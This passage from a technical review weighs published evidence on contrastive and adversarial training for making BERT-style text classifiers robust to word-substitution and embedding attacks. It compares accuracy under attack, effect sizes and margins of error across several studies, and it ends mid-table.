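The larger effect on intents could come from their many classes, which leave few same-label negatives, but this is conjecture and the results don't test it well. The gain doesn't rise steadily with the number of classes across the three intent datasets, but even with 64 balanced classes and a batch of 32, a query has fewer than one same-label negative on average, so more classes would reduce that number only slightly.

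Another possible explanation is that the contrastive loss may help more with unfamiliar wording. Pan and colleagues measured its contribution on difficult queries for the intent datasets, but on ordinary development sets for GLUE. On the full intent test sets, the whole method gained 1.0 point, half its gain on the difficult queries. If the contrastive loss accounts for the same share of the gain in both cases, it contributes about 0.65 points on the full sets, not far from the 0.5 on GLUE.

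Researchers could settle the question fairly easily with CLINC, because each of its 150 intents belongs to one of ten areas. They could train on the same queries twice, once with the intents as labels and once with the areas, so that only the number of classes changes, and measure what the contrastive loss adds each time.

### How much could the search explain?

Pan and colleagues tried many more settings for the full method than for the versions they compared it with, which gave it more chances to score well. For each task, they searched over 120 combinations of ε, τ and λ for the full method, but only four values of ε for adversarial training alone. Plain fine-tuning has none of these settings. The GLUE scores are also development-set scores. For the intent datasets, Pan and colleagues list only training and test queries and don't say which they used to choose the settings.

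Scores vary between training runs, so a wider search is more likely to find a high score by chance. If the contrastive loss had no effect, the best of 120 runs that differ only by chance would on average score about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0. The standard deviations between seeds that Zhu and colleagues measured are largest on RTE and CoLA and about 0.5 points or less on the other tasks. With these values, the wider search alone would raise the seven-task average by about 0.9 points, more than the 0.5 points that the contrastive loss appears to add.

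The 0.9 figure is probably too high, because some of the 120 settings must have been too poor to produce the best score. But chance differences this large do occur. Zhu and colleagues used one ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large model that scored 69.9 on CoLA, while the median of their five ordinary runs was 67.6. That model was trained without adversarial copies and still beat the full method's 69.4.

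The contrastive loss added 0.4 points on each of the two largest tasks, MNLI and QQP. The wider search should account for at most about 0.15 points of each gain, because the standard deviation between seeds on these tasks was 0.1 or less when Zhu and colleagues trained with FreeLB. A small real benefit on GLUE therefore seems likely, but the average gain of 0.5 points is not a reliable measure of it.

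Gains on development sets can also shrink on unseen data. With FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues improved RoBERTa-Large by about 1.2 points on the development sets of these seven tasks. On GLUE's hidden test sets, they used an ensemble of seven models for each task and raised the overall score by only 0.3 points, from 88.5 to 88.8. The two averages cover somewhat different tasks, however, and a single smaller BERT gained 1.1 points on the hidden sets, so gains don't always shrink. Pan and colleagues report no hidden-test scores.

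### The tie with FreeLB

FreeLB, which has no contrastive loss, also averages 89.4 on the seven development sets. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because Pan and colleagues score MRPC by F1 and Zhu and colleagues by accuracy. F1 tends to be higher on this task; on the hidden test set, FreeLB's F1 was 93.1 and its accuracy 90.8. Without MRPC, FreeLB averages 89.0 and the full method 88.8.

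FreeLB's figures are medians of five runs with the same settings, so a lucky seed affects them less. The full method scores higher on MNLI (91.1 against 90.6), while FreeLB scores higher on CoLA and RTE, where chance affects results most. For someone who only wants higher accuracy on GLUE-like tasks, a contrastive loss on single-step adversarial copies looks about as good as several adversarial steps with no contrastive loss.

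### CARL against FreeLB

Qiu and colleagues compared their contrastive method directly with FreeLB, using the same code and ALBERT as the encoder. They tuned FreeLB's settings for each dataset and carried them over to CARL unchanged, which makes the comparison fairer to the baseline than the one in Pan and colleagues' ablation. RAR is their second method, which reconstructs the original words instead of using a contrastive loss. The scores are averages over three seeds:

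| Dataset | Plain ALBERT | FreeLB | CARL | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.16 | 93.23 | 93.77 | 93.73 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 73.93 | 74.28 | 74.65 | 74.88 |
| Yelp | 93.55 | 93.93 | 94.55 | 94.40 |
| AG's News | 89.90 | 90.85 | 92.05 | 91.75 |

CARL scored 0.37 to 1.20 points higher than FreeLB, with an average gain of 0.68. RAR, which uses no contrastive loss, gained 0.62 on average and beat CARL on Yahoo! Answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the encoder a second task on the adversarial copies, whether or not that task is contrastive.

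The gains are also small in absolute numbers. Three of the test sets have 2,000 texts each, so CARL's lead over FreeLB is about seven texts on Yahoo! Answers and 24 on AG's News. Qiu and colleagues give no standard deviations. Their AG's News baseline was also low. They trained on half the dataset, and their plain ALBERT scored 89.9%, while plain BERT scored 95.3% in Wu and Yeung's experiments. A gain of 1.2 points is easier to achieve from a lower baseline because there are more errors to correct.

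### Why SCAT loses accuracy

In Wu and Yeung's experiments, clean accuracy moved the other way. SCAT scored 2.9 points lower on average than ordinary supervised training. They tested pretrained BERT and a network of the same design that started from random weights, with these results in per cent:

| Encoder and dataset | Supervised training | Contrastive training on random copies, encoder frozen | SCAT, encoder frozen | SCAT, then full fine-tuning |
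|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG's News | 95.3 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 95.4 |
| BERT, DBpedia | 99.4 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.4 |
| Random start, AG's News | 92.3 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| Random start, DBpedia | 98.7 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 99.2 |

The frozen encoder explains most of the drop in accuracy. Contrastive training on random copies, with no adversarial ones, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average, slightly more than SCAT did. When Wu and Yeung then trained the whole network on the labels, the drop disappeared, and the networks that started from random weights did better than with supervised training alone. The fine-tuned results come from one run each, and the other contrastive results from three. While the encoder is frozen, training on labels can change only the single layer on top of it. If the contrastive stage has discarded a distinction between two news topics, that layer can't recover it.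 Pan and colleagues train jointly, so they use the labels to correct the encoder at every update.

The kind of copy SCAT trains on probably also contributes to its drop in clean accuracy. Pan and colleagues shift embeddings very slightly, while SCAT replaces nearly a third of the words before its adversarial step even begins, so its encoder has to treat quite different texts as equivalent. Wu and Yeung also fine-tuned an ordinary BERT with labelled adversarial texts added to its training set, without the contrastive loss or the freezing. Its clean accuracy on AG's News fell from 95.3% to 94.7% with texts from TextFooler and to 94.3% with texts from BERT-Attack. That is a difference of only six to ten of the 1,000 test texts, but it suggests that real word substitutions can reduce clean accuracy somewhat on their own. Full fine-tuning avoids SCAT's drop in clean accuracy but loses much of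 its resistance to attack.

### Later evidence

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared seven published defences on full test sets. They trained the smaller versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with FreeLB and PGD on four tasks: two sets of film reviews, MRPC, and a set of science questions that test whether one statement implies another. They say they left contrastive methods, including that of Pan and colleagues, unexplored, so their work shows more about how well the adversarial half of the method holds up than the contrastive half.

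FreeLB raised clean accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of encoder and task, by 0.4 points on average. PGD raised it in only five and lowered the average by 0.2. Wang and Lin used one default set of perturbation settings throughout, so these figures may be closer to what a user would get without searching extensively for better settings. FreeLB's average gain was 0.8 points for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa, but DeBERTa, the newest of the three encoders, lost 0.2, mostly because of a drop of 1.5 on MRPC. If that pattern is real, gains measured on BERT and RoBERTa may overstate how much adversarial training helps later encoders.

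In the master's thesis *Robust Sentiment Analysis with Minimal Preprocessing*, Pedapapu (2025) trained classifiers with both single-step embedding perturbations and a contrastive loss, then tested them on film reviews and tweets. On clean reviews, accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points for BERT and about 1.8 for ELECTRA, another pretrained encoder. On clean tweets, it fell by 0.2 points for BERT and 1.7 for ELECTRA. The test sets had about 1,000 texts each, so BERT's changes amount to four reviews and two tweets.

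The thesis is weak evidence either way because its comparison changes too many things at once. The new models trained for 12 passes through the data instead of the baseline's three, at a higher learning rate and with typos, emojis and slang added to some of the training texts. The contrastive loss also pulls together texts with the same label rather than a text and its own adversarial copy. The largest gain, 10.9 points on film reviews, was for an LSTM that started from random weights and whose baseline version was still close to guessing after three passes. Longer training is the most likely reason for that gain, especially as Pedapapu describes a safeguard that turns off adversarial perturbations for LSTMs.

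## Reported accuracy under attack

Pan and colleagues, whose method is closest to the basic recipe, did not attack their classifiers, so their gains on GLUE and the intent datasets don't directly show whether the method protects against rewording. The closest indirect evidence is discouraging, because BERT's accuracy under TextFooler barely changed when Li and colleagues trained it against embedding perturbations of up to 0.01.

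Four other groups report results under attack. Meng and colleagues used attacks that replace real words, as did Wu and Yeung. Qiu and colleagues perturbed embeddings, and Miao and colleagues used a fixed collection of difficult sentence pairs.

### BERT with and without the contrastive stage

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT either on clean texts only or with adversarial training, each with and without a contrastive stage beforehand. For the adversarial training, they used the Geometry Attack to make new adversarial copies of the texts in every batch. They then attacked every model with the Geometry Attack, TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, using 7,600 test texts from AG's News, 5,000 from DBpedia, 2,000 from Yelp and 1,000 from IMDB.

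On AG's News, TextFooler flipped 87.6% of plain BERT's correct labels. The success rate was 80.7% with the contrastive stage, 25.1% with adversarial training and 23.5% with both. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of correct labels that survived gives these accuracies after TextFooler, in per cent:

| Dataset | Plain BERT | Contrastive stage | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
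| AG's News | 11.7 | 18.2 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| DBpedia | 20.5 | 25.3 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Yelp | 5.5 | 11.4 | 45.8 | 48.0 |
| IMDB | 0.9 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 23.5 |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy under attack. On AG's News, it adds 59 points to plain BERT, while the contrastive stage adds 6.5 points on its own and 1.5 on top of adversarial training. Clean accuracy differed by at most one point between the four versions on any dataset, so it explains very little of the improvement.

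That last 1.5 points is close to what sampling error could produce. The margin of error on the difference would be 1.4 points if the two models had been tested on separate samples of 7,600 texts, but it is probably smaller because they were tested on the same texts. The 1.7-point gain on DBpedia also slightly exceeds its margin of about 1.5 points. The gains on Yelp and IMDB are well within their margins of 3.1 and 3.7 points.

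Accuracy also varies between training runs, which adds to the doubt, and Meng and colleagues do not report how much. In Wu and Yeung's three runs of SCAT on AG's News, accuracy after TextFooler attacks ranged from 43.8% to 46.9%, so two runs of one method can easily differ by 1.5 points.

However, adding the contrastive stage to adversarial training lowered the success rate of all four attacks on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 3.3 points and by 1.8 on average. These 16 results are not independent, because on each dataset the four attacks were run against the same two trained models. If the stage had no effect, it would still lower attack success on all four datasets by chance about one time in 16. A small benefit on top of adversarial training is likely, but nobody has measured its size well.

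Adding the contrastive stage to adversarial training did not generally increase the share of words that an attack has to replace. On IMDB, adversarial training alone raised TextFooler's share from 6.5% to 12.7%, and the share was 12.4% with the contrastive stage. Across TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, the share was slightly lower with the contrastive stage in ten of the 12 comparisons. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is because their training copies came from the Geometry Attack and may not match the changes other attacks make. But both models trained on copies from the Geometry Attack, so this doesn't explain why the contrastive stage didn't increase the share.

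### Back-translated copies and text from elsewhere

A contrastive stage could help even without adversarial copies, because BERT sees the dataset for longer and learns to tell its texts apart. To check this, Meng and colleagues ran the same stage with copies made by translating each text into a Romance language and back. Followed by ordinary fine-tuning, this version lowered attack success rates by an average of 2.6 points across the 16 combinations, compared with 6.9 for adversarial copies, so more than a third of the benefit doesn't require adversarial copies.

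The difference was largest on IMDB, where TextFooler's success rate was 99.0% against plain BERT, 96.6% after the back-translation stage and 87.8% after the adversarial stage.

The adversarial stage lowered the success rate of PWWS by 7.3 points on average, and the back-translation stage lowered it by 2.1. PWWS relies on WordNet rather than the word vectors shared by the Geometry Attack and TextFooler, so these results are evidence that the adversarial version did not simply learn TextFooler's synonyms.

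Much of the benefit depends on using text from the classifier's own dataset in the contrastive stage. On AG's News, TextFooler's success rate was 87.6% against plain BERT, 84.0% after a contrastive stage on DBpedia's encyclopedia entries, and 80.7% after one on the news items themselves. The corresponding rates on IMDB were 99.0%, 95.7% and 87.8%. DBpedia therefore gave about half the benefit of the classifier's own texts on AG's News and less than a third on IMDB. In both cases, adversarial copies of encyclopedia entries protected the classifier about as well as back-translated copies of its own texts. Meng and colleagues think a much larger unlabelled collection would help more, but they lacked the computing power to try one.

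For every attack and dataset tested, adversarial texts made against plain BERT fooled the contrastively trained model less often than texts made against that model fooled plain BERT. With TextFooler on AG's News, the rates were 19.7% and 55.0%. On Yelp and IMDB, the gaps were only 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points.

This imbalance is some evidence that the contrastive stage makes BERT more robust, because fooling a more robust model takes a harder text. The 19.7% figure alone is not evidence of this, since TextFooler flipped 80.7% of the same model's correct labels when it attacked the model directly.

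### SCAT against random copies

Wu and Yeung tested SCAT on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, with the encoder frozen after the contrastive stage. They compared it with contrastive training on the random versions of each text alone. The accuracy of BERT after each attack, in per cent, was:

| Dataset and training | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack without antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, plain | 16.6 | 19.8 | 41.7 |
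| AG's News, two random versions | 38.1 | 36.8 | 52.2 |
| AG's News, three random versions | 44.4 | 41.9 | 55.9 |
| AG's News, SCAT | 45.1 | 31.7 | 58.7 |
| DBpedia, plain | 20.1 | 16.8 | 46.1 |
| DBpedia, two random versions | 32.5 | 24.5 | 56.3 |
| DBpedia, SCAT | 48.3 | 27.2 | 74.3 |

SCAT raised BERT's accuracy on AG's News after the TextFooler attack by 28.5 points, but contrastive learning with only two random versions of each text raised it by 21.5. SCAT compares two random versions and an adversarial one, and having a third version is an advantage even if it isn't adversarial. When Wu and Yeung replaced the adversarial version with a third random one, accuracy was 44.4%, only 0.7 points below SCAT. The standard deviation between SCAT's own runs was 1.3 points.

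SCAT did worse under unfiltered BERT-Attack than contrastive training on random versions. All three runs with two random versions scored higher than every SCAT run, though the closest pair was only 0.3 points apart, and three random versions did better still. Wu and Yeung say this is because a model trained on random substitutions is used to unnatural ones, while SCAT's generator filters out antonyms. They give these results less weight because a text with misplaced antonyms may be easy to detect by other means. But for a topic classifier, an antonym usually doesn't change the correct label, so most of these failures are probably real errors.

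The paper's DBpedia results are better evidence that the adversarial copies help. There, SCAT beat contrastive learning with two random versions of each text under every attack, by 15.8 points under TextFooler and by 18.0 under BERT-Attack without antonyms. Wu and Yeung tested three random versions only on AG's News, so part of the DBpedia lead may again come from SCAT's extra version.

A network with BERT's architecture and random initial weights provides a fairer test. On AG's News, its accuracy after TextFooler was 19.7% with three random versions and 25.4% with SCAT. After BERT-Attack without antonyms, it was 31.2% and 44.0%, respectively. The adversarial copies clearly helped this network, but for pretrained BERT on the same dataset they added little or did harm, depending on the attack.

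### Why the two papers rank the methods differently

Wu and Yeung found that contrastive training worked better than adversarial training, while Meng and colleagues found adversarial training much better. Both groups tested BERT on AG's News with TextFooler but trained it differently. After the contrastive stage, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, while Wu and Yeung normally kept the encoder frozen. For adversarial training, Meng and colleagues generated new adversarial examples for each batch. Wu and Yeung attacked the model once, added the resulting texts to the training set and trained a new BERT on it.

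Both papers include a side experiment that uses the other group's choice. With those included, the accuracies after TextFooler, in per cent, are:

| Training | Meng and colleagues | Wu and Yeung |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| Contrastive stage, then full fine-tuning | 18.2 | 21.5 |
| Contrastive stage, encoder frozen | not tested | 43.8 |
| Adversarial training, copies made once | about 38 | 29.0 |
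| Adversarial training, fresh copies | 70.7 | not tested |

The 38% figure assumes a clean accuracy of about 94%, because Meng and colleagues report only TextFooler's success rate (59.4%) for that model. SCAT's figures come from a single run.

The two papers' results agree wherever they tested the same thing. In both, a contrastive stage followed by full fine-tuning adds five to seven points of accuracy under attack, and adversarial training on adversarial copies made once adds more. SCAT scores higher than its competitor in Wu and Yeung's main comparison because SCAT's encoder is frozen and the competitor trained on old copies. The competitor scored lower even though its training copies came from TextFooler, the attack used in the test.

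Neither group compared a frozen contrastive encoder with adversarial training on fresh copies. Judging by the table, adversarial training should be much more accurate under TextFooler, at roughly 71% against 44%, although the two groups ran the attack with different settings. The Geometry Attack's word vectors may also have helped adversarial training somewhat against TextFooler. Under PWWS, Meng and colleagues' figures imply accuracies of 34% for plain BERT, 42% with the contrastive stage and 70% with adversarial training, so the ranking does not depend on those vectors.

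Independent work confirms that fresh copies matter, at least for long texts. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers on word-substituted copies with no contrastive loss. They counted a text as safe only if neither TextFooler nor their own search-based attack could flip its label. Both attacks could change at most a tenth of the words and had to keep the text fluent, which is why plain BERT did much better on IMDB here than in the tests by Meng and colleagues. The share of safe texts, in per cent and averaged over three runs, was:

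| Training | IMDB | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 41.2 | 80.5 |
| TextFooler copies, made once | 49.0 | 83.5 |
| TextFooler copies, made fresh | 67.4 | 84.0 |
| Twelve random copies of each text | 60.1 | 84.2 |
| FreeLB | 62.5 | 82.1 |

Fresh copies added 18 points on IMDB but only half a point on short reviews. The number of possible copies probably explains the difference. Under these rules, a short review has about 28 allowed variants on average, so a copy made in advance covers a fair share of them. An IMDB review has about $10^{64}$. Fresh copies also added almost no training time on IMDB, where training took 56 to 58 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning with either kind of copy.

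Random copies also did surprisingly well in Ivgi and Berant's experiments, where they were drawn from the allowed synonyms without using the model. On IMDB, training with twelve random copies per text gave higher accuracy under attack than training with one TextFooler copy made in advance. Given this result and SCAT's, any test of adversarial copies needs a comparison with random ones, in equal numbers where possible.

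These accuracies are upper limits, since a better search might flip more labels. TextFooler is still in regular use. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), for example, uses it to compare a new defence for BERT with eleven earlier ones. But stronger attacks now exist. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, which searches for substitutions with a genetic algorithm. A small convolutional classifier's accuracy fell from 76.8% on clean text to 27.6% under BAE and 5.8% under GAversary. Part of GAversary's advantage is that it changed more words, 21% compared with 13% for BAE.

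### CARL under attacks on its embeddings

Qiu and colleagues attacked their ALBERT classifiers in embedding space with PGD, using the 2,000 AG's News test texts and three limits on the size of the perturbation. Accuracy in per cent, including that of RAR, their word-reconstruction method, was:

| Model | Clean text | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ALBERT | 89.90 | 86.60 | 72.60 | 70.20 |
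| FreeLB | 90.85 | 88.80 | 80.25 | 78.00 |
| CARL | 92.05 | 90.00 | 81.40 | 80.10 |
| RAR | 91.75 | 89.80 | 80.50 | 78.60 |

At the largest limit, CARL scored 9.9 points higher than plain ALBERT, while FreeLB, which uses no contrastive loss, scored 7.8 points higher. CARL therefore led FreeLB by 2.1 points under attack, compared with 1.2 points on clean text. The attack reduced FreeLB's accuracy by 14.1% of its clean value and CARL's by 13.0%. With 2,000 texts, the margin of error on the 2.1-point lead would be about 2.5 points if the two models had been tested on separate samples. The contrastive loss may have made the classifier slightly harder to attack, but most of its measured benefit is higher accuracy with or without an attack.

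The attack's largest limit exceeds the size of the perturbations used to train CARL. On AG's News, CARL built each training perturbation in three steps of 0.01 with no random start, so none could be longer than 0.03. If the attack's limit uses the same measure of length, some of CARL's robustness extends to perturbations about three times as large.

Qiu and colleagues did not run any attacks with real words. Other work shows that training on perturbed embeddings can either help or harm resistance to such attacks. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tests detectors of machine-written text built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. A word-substitution attack called A2T succeeded 45.5% of the time against the undefended detector. Virtual adversarial training, which perturbs embeddings, lowered that rate to 29.1%, but TAVAT, a variant that also perturbs them, raised it to 54.6%. The paper's own defence,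 which trains on adversarial texts, lowered the rate to 5.1%.

### SCAL on sentence pairs written to fool a model

Miao and colleagues tested SCAL, the labelled version of their method, on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs from *Adversarial NLI* (2019). A classifier has to decide whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People tried to write sentences that a particular model would get wrong. The test set contains only pairs that that model got wrong and whose labels other people confirmed.

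For comparison, Miao and colleagues copied results from *InfoBERT* (2020). The method of that name adds two extra terms to the training loss, one of which uses InfoNCE to tie the representation of a sentence to the words that the model can rely on most. Their tables leave out the results for ordinary fine-tuning, which the earlier paper also reports. With those restored, accuracy on the test pairs, in per cent, was:

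| Encoder and training data | Plain | FreeLB | InfoBERT | SCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary pairs | 26.5 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary pairs | 33.2 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
| BERT, adversarial pairs added | 49.3 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial pairs added | 53.7 | 56.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 |

With 3,200 test pairs, the margin of error on the difference between two methods is a little over two points. SCAL leads InfoBERT by more than that only in the first row. In the other three rows, their scores differ by less than the margin of error.

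In the first row, SCAL only brought BERT up to the level of guessing, which would be right about 33% of the time with three possible labels. Plain BERT is below that level because of how the pairs were selected. According to *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), the writers targeted BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa in the other two. On the first round, plain BERT scored 21.8% and plain RoBERTa 49.2%. SCAL raised BERT's score on that round to 31.0% but lowered RoBERTa's to 46.3%.

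A test set built from one model's errors is especially hard for that model, so almost any change to the model can improve its score somewhat. For example, *InfoBERT* reports that BERT-Large scored 0.0% on texts that TextFooler had made against that model, while RoBERTa-Large, with no defence, scored 56.6% on the same texts.

ANLI also tests more than resistance to rewording. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) notes that if a target model is weak at reasoning about numbers, writers will produce many pairs that require such reasoning. Adding adversarial pairs to the training data raised plain BERT's accuracy by 22.8 points, far more than any of the training methods did. SCAL's results are therefore evidence about difficult language understanding and do not show whether SCAL would resist a word-substitution attack.

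### Whether closer pairs explain the robustness

To see whether contrastive training really brings texts and their attacked versions together, Meng and colleagues measured two average distances for each model: from a text to its attacked version, and from a text to other texts. The table gives them in that order:

| Dataset | Plain BERT | Contrastive stage | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
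| AG's News | 2.4, 3.9 | 1.8, 4.0 | 0.7, 4.1 | 0.7, 4.4 |
| DBpedia | 2.8, 4.8 | 2.3, 5.1 | 0.4, 4.9 | 0.4, 5.2 |
| Yelp | 3.5, 3.7 | 2.9, 4.0 | 0.7, 3.2 | 0.5, 3.4 |
| IMDB | 3.0, 3.7 | 2.3, 3.8 | 0.6, 3.4 | 0.6, 3.8 |

Before ordinary fine-tuning, the contrastive stage brings attacked texts 0.5 to 0.7 closer to their originals on every dataset and moves other texts slightly farther away, as intended. Adversarial training alone reduces the distance between attacked texts and their originals far more.

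But all the attacked texts in this test came from attacks on plain BERT. The attacks selected words that changed plain BERT's output, so the distances for plain BERT are bound to be large. They would probably be shorter for any other model, even a second BERT fine-tuned the same way with a different random seed. Some of the drop from 2.4 to 1.8 on AG's News may therefore not be due to contrastive training.

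Short distances on these texts also don't guarantee resistance to a new attack. After adversarial training, the average distance to an attacked version was 0.6 on IMDB and 0.7 on AG's News. But when TextFooler was run directly against the trained models, it changed 75.3% of correct predictions on IMDB and 25.1% on AG's News. IMDB's reviews are almost seven times as long as the news items, so the attack can try changing many more words and can find changes that the saved texts do not contain.

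Qiu and colleagues attacked each model separately, which avoided the problem of saved texts. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, the average distance between a text's representation and that of its perturbed version was 8.41 for plain ALBERT, 6.48 for FreeLB, 5.34 for CARL and 5.12 for RAR. Ranking the models by cosine similarity gave the same order. Distance alone did not determine robustness. RAR had the closest pairs, but its accuracy under attack was 78.6%, below CARL's 80.1% and barely above the 78.0% of FreeLB, whose pairs were much farther apart.

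CARL and RAR differ by only 30 texts, so RAR may not be the weaker of the two. But the step from FreeLB to RAR is hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter distances make predictions more robust, because the distance fell by a fifth while accuracy under attack rose by less than the 0.9 points RAR gained on clean text. Qiu and colleagues conclude that shorter distances do not always mean more robust predictions. They suggest that CARL does better because its contrastive task, like classification, works on the representation of the whole sentence, whereas RAR's task works on individual words. Unlike RAR, CARL also pushes texts with different labels apart, which could leave more room for a text to move before its predicted label changes.

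## When to use it instead of another defence

Adversarial training on fresh word substitutions protected BERT much better than a contrastive stage did, but on long film reviews it took more than 50 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Several defences that take less compute are also designed to keep the output stable when the wording changes. They act on the classifier's predictions, on its word embeddings or on the text before the classifier labels it, and some need no adversarial copies.

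### Pulling the pair together without negatives

The smallest change to the method is to drop the negatives and penalise the difference between the two predictions. *SMART* (2019) brought this approach to the fine-tuning of pretrained language models, using a regulariser that goes back to the virtual adversarial training of Miyato and colleagues. Write $p$ for the predicted probabilities on the original text and $q_r$ for those after a perturbation $r$ of its embeddings. The loss is

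$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_s \max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} \left[ \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_r) + \mathrm{KL}(q_r \,\|\, p) \right]$$

This method finds the perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction most, then trains the classifier to reduce that change. *SMART* recommends it particularly when labelled data are scarce and the classifier could easily overfit.

*R-Drop* (2021) leaves out the search and instead runs each text through the network twice with different dropout, penalising the divergence between the two predictions in both directions. The two predictions differ only because of random dropout, so R-Drop is a regulariser, and there is no particular reason to expect it to make the classifier resistant to attack. R-Drop takes about 2 times as much computation as plain fine-tuning, the contrastive method about 2.3 times, and SMART with a one-step search about 2.7 times. SMART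 takes slightly more than the contrastive method because it needs an extra forward pass from a random starting point.

A divergence loss acts directly on the classifier's output, so a projection head can't mask a changed label. In the earlier film example, where an attack flipped the label but InfoNCE was only four billionths, the divergence is 3.86 in either direction. Divergence works less well near the class boundary. If the correct class has a probability of 0.52 for the original and 0.48 for the copy, the label flips but the divergence is only 0.003, while cross-entropy on the copy would be 0.73.

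Another way to do without negatives is to give each altered text a fixed target. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, did this for the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With $f_0$ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $f_\theta$ for the one in training, they minimise

$$\sum_i \max_{S_i'} \left\| f_0(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i') \right\|^2$$

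where $S_i'$ is a version of sentence $S_i$ with one character changed. The encoder can't lower this loss by giving every sentence the same vector, because the targets differ. The method needs neither labels nor negatives.

To find a damaging edit, the program puts a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters there. It rejects edits that create a new English word, since changing one letter can turn the name of one object into another. Attacking a batch of 128 sentences takes 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough attack that gave almost the same robustness.

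Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the encoder on AG's News without training on its labels. Accuracy against an attacker who could change one character rose from 44.5% to 63.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.0%. Using a single random edit per sentence, with no search, gave 9.9 of those 18.7 points. The gain applies to misspellings. The researchers did not test word substitutions, which they regard as too likely to change the meaning.

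Negative examples matter most when there are no labels and no fixed target, since nothing else stops the representations from collapsing. With labels, they may still help by leaving more room between classes, as *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) argues for image classifiers. It reasons that the nearest competing examples determine how far an image can move before its label changes, so the loss should push those away hardest. Its method compares each image with only its closest competitors, which also saves computation.

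InfoNCE can push apart examples that share a label, which works against classification. This problem is worst with two or three classes. A divergence loss avoids it, so it is sensible to try one before InfoNCE for a sentiment classifier.

### Moving words instead of sentences

A long text has far too many synonym versions to train on, but each word has only a few synonyms. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, therefore apply the pull and push to word embeddings. Their method, FTML, takes up to eight synonyms of a word $w$, the set $S$, and the same number of random words, the set $N$. With $d$ for the distance between embeddings, the loss is

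$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w' \in S} d(w, w') - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde{w} \in N} \min(d(w, \tilde{w}), \alpha) + \alpha$$

The cap $\alpha$ ends the push once a random word is far enough away. Setting it to zero removes the push, which gave the lowest clean accuracy in tests with a convolutional network. Words with several meanings then link unrelated synonyms, and the network can no longer tell them apart.

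Yang and colleagues also replaced their loss with a contrastive one that has a temperature, and ran the same four attacks on both. Besides PWWS, these were genetic and particle swarm attacks, which search over many combinations, and a label-only attack, which sees no confidence scores. ASCC, for comparison, trains on adversarial mixtures of synonym embeddings. The accuracy of BERT on IMDB, in per cent, was:

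| Training | Clean text | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm | Label-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 16.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| FTML | 91.3 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Contrastive loss on words | 92.1 | 71.9 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| ASCC | 81.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 63.1 | 69.5 |

On BERT, models trained with the contrastive loss scored 9 to 20 points lower than those trained with FTML, but the comparison may be unfair. The contrastive loss's temperature, 20, was chosen on the convolutional network, where word vectors start out 8.54 apart on average, compared with 1.48 in BERT. At that temperature, the total pull on the synonyms is also at most a twentieth of FTML's. On the convolutional network, the gap was only 1.3 to 2.5 points.

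All these figures make defences that use a synonym list look more robust than they are, because the attacks took their replacements from the same synonym sets used in training. In one example, FTML training put "substantial" at an average distance of 0.0004 from a group of its synonyms and 6.69 from an unrelated group. Swapping one synonym for another then hardly changes the input, which probably explains why FTML scored exactly 70.0% on Yahoo! Answers under all four attacks. An attacker who takes replacements from a language model can use words that aren't on the synonym list.

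FTML adds little computing time. A pass over IMDB took 12 minutes with it, 11 without it and 100 with ASCC. However, FTML needs one embedding per word, and BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so Yang and colleagues added whole words to the vocabulary, which grew from 30,522 entries to 59,734. When they covered only the 30,000 most frequent words instead of 50,000, accuracy under the PWWS attack fell from 81.2% to 64.7%.

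### Evening out the influence of words

Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning*, reason that because most attacks replace the most influential words first, a classifier that relies on all its words about equally should be harder to fool. Their method, SIWCon, ranks words by how strongly the correct class's score responds to each word's embedding. It makes one copy of the text by randomly removing words from the top 40% and another by removing words from the bottom 40%. A contrastive loss pulls the text and both copies together and pushes the other texts in the batch away.

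They attacked 600 texts from each of three sets of film reviews and averaged five training runs. DeepWordBug misspells words and TextFooler replaces them. The accuracy of BERT after each attack, in per cent, was:

| Training | MR, DeepWordBug | MR, TextFooler | SST-2, DeepWordBug | SST-2, TextFooler | IMDB, DeepWordBug | IMDB, TextFooler |
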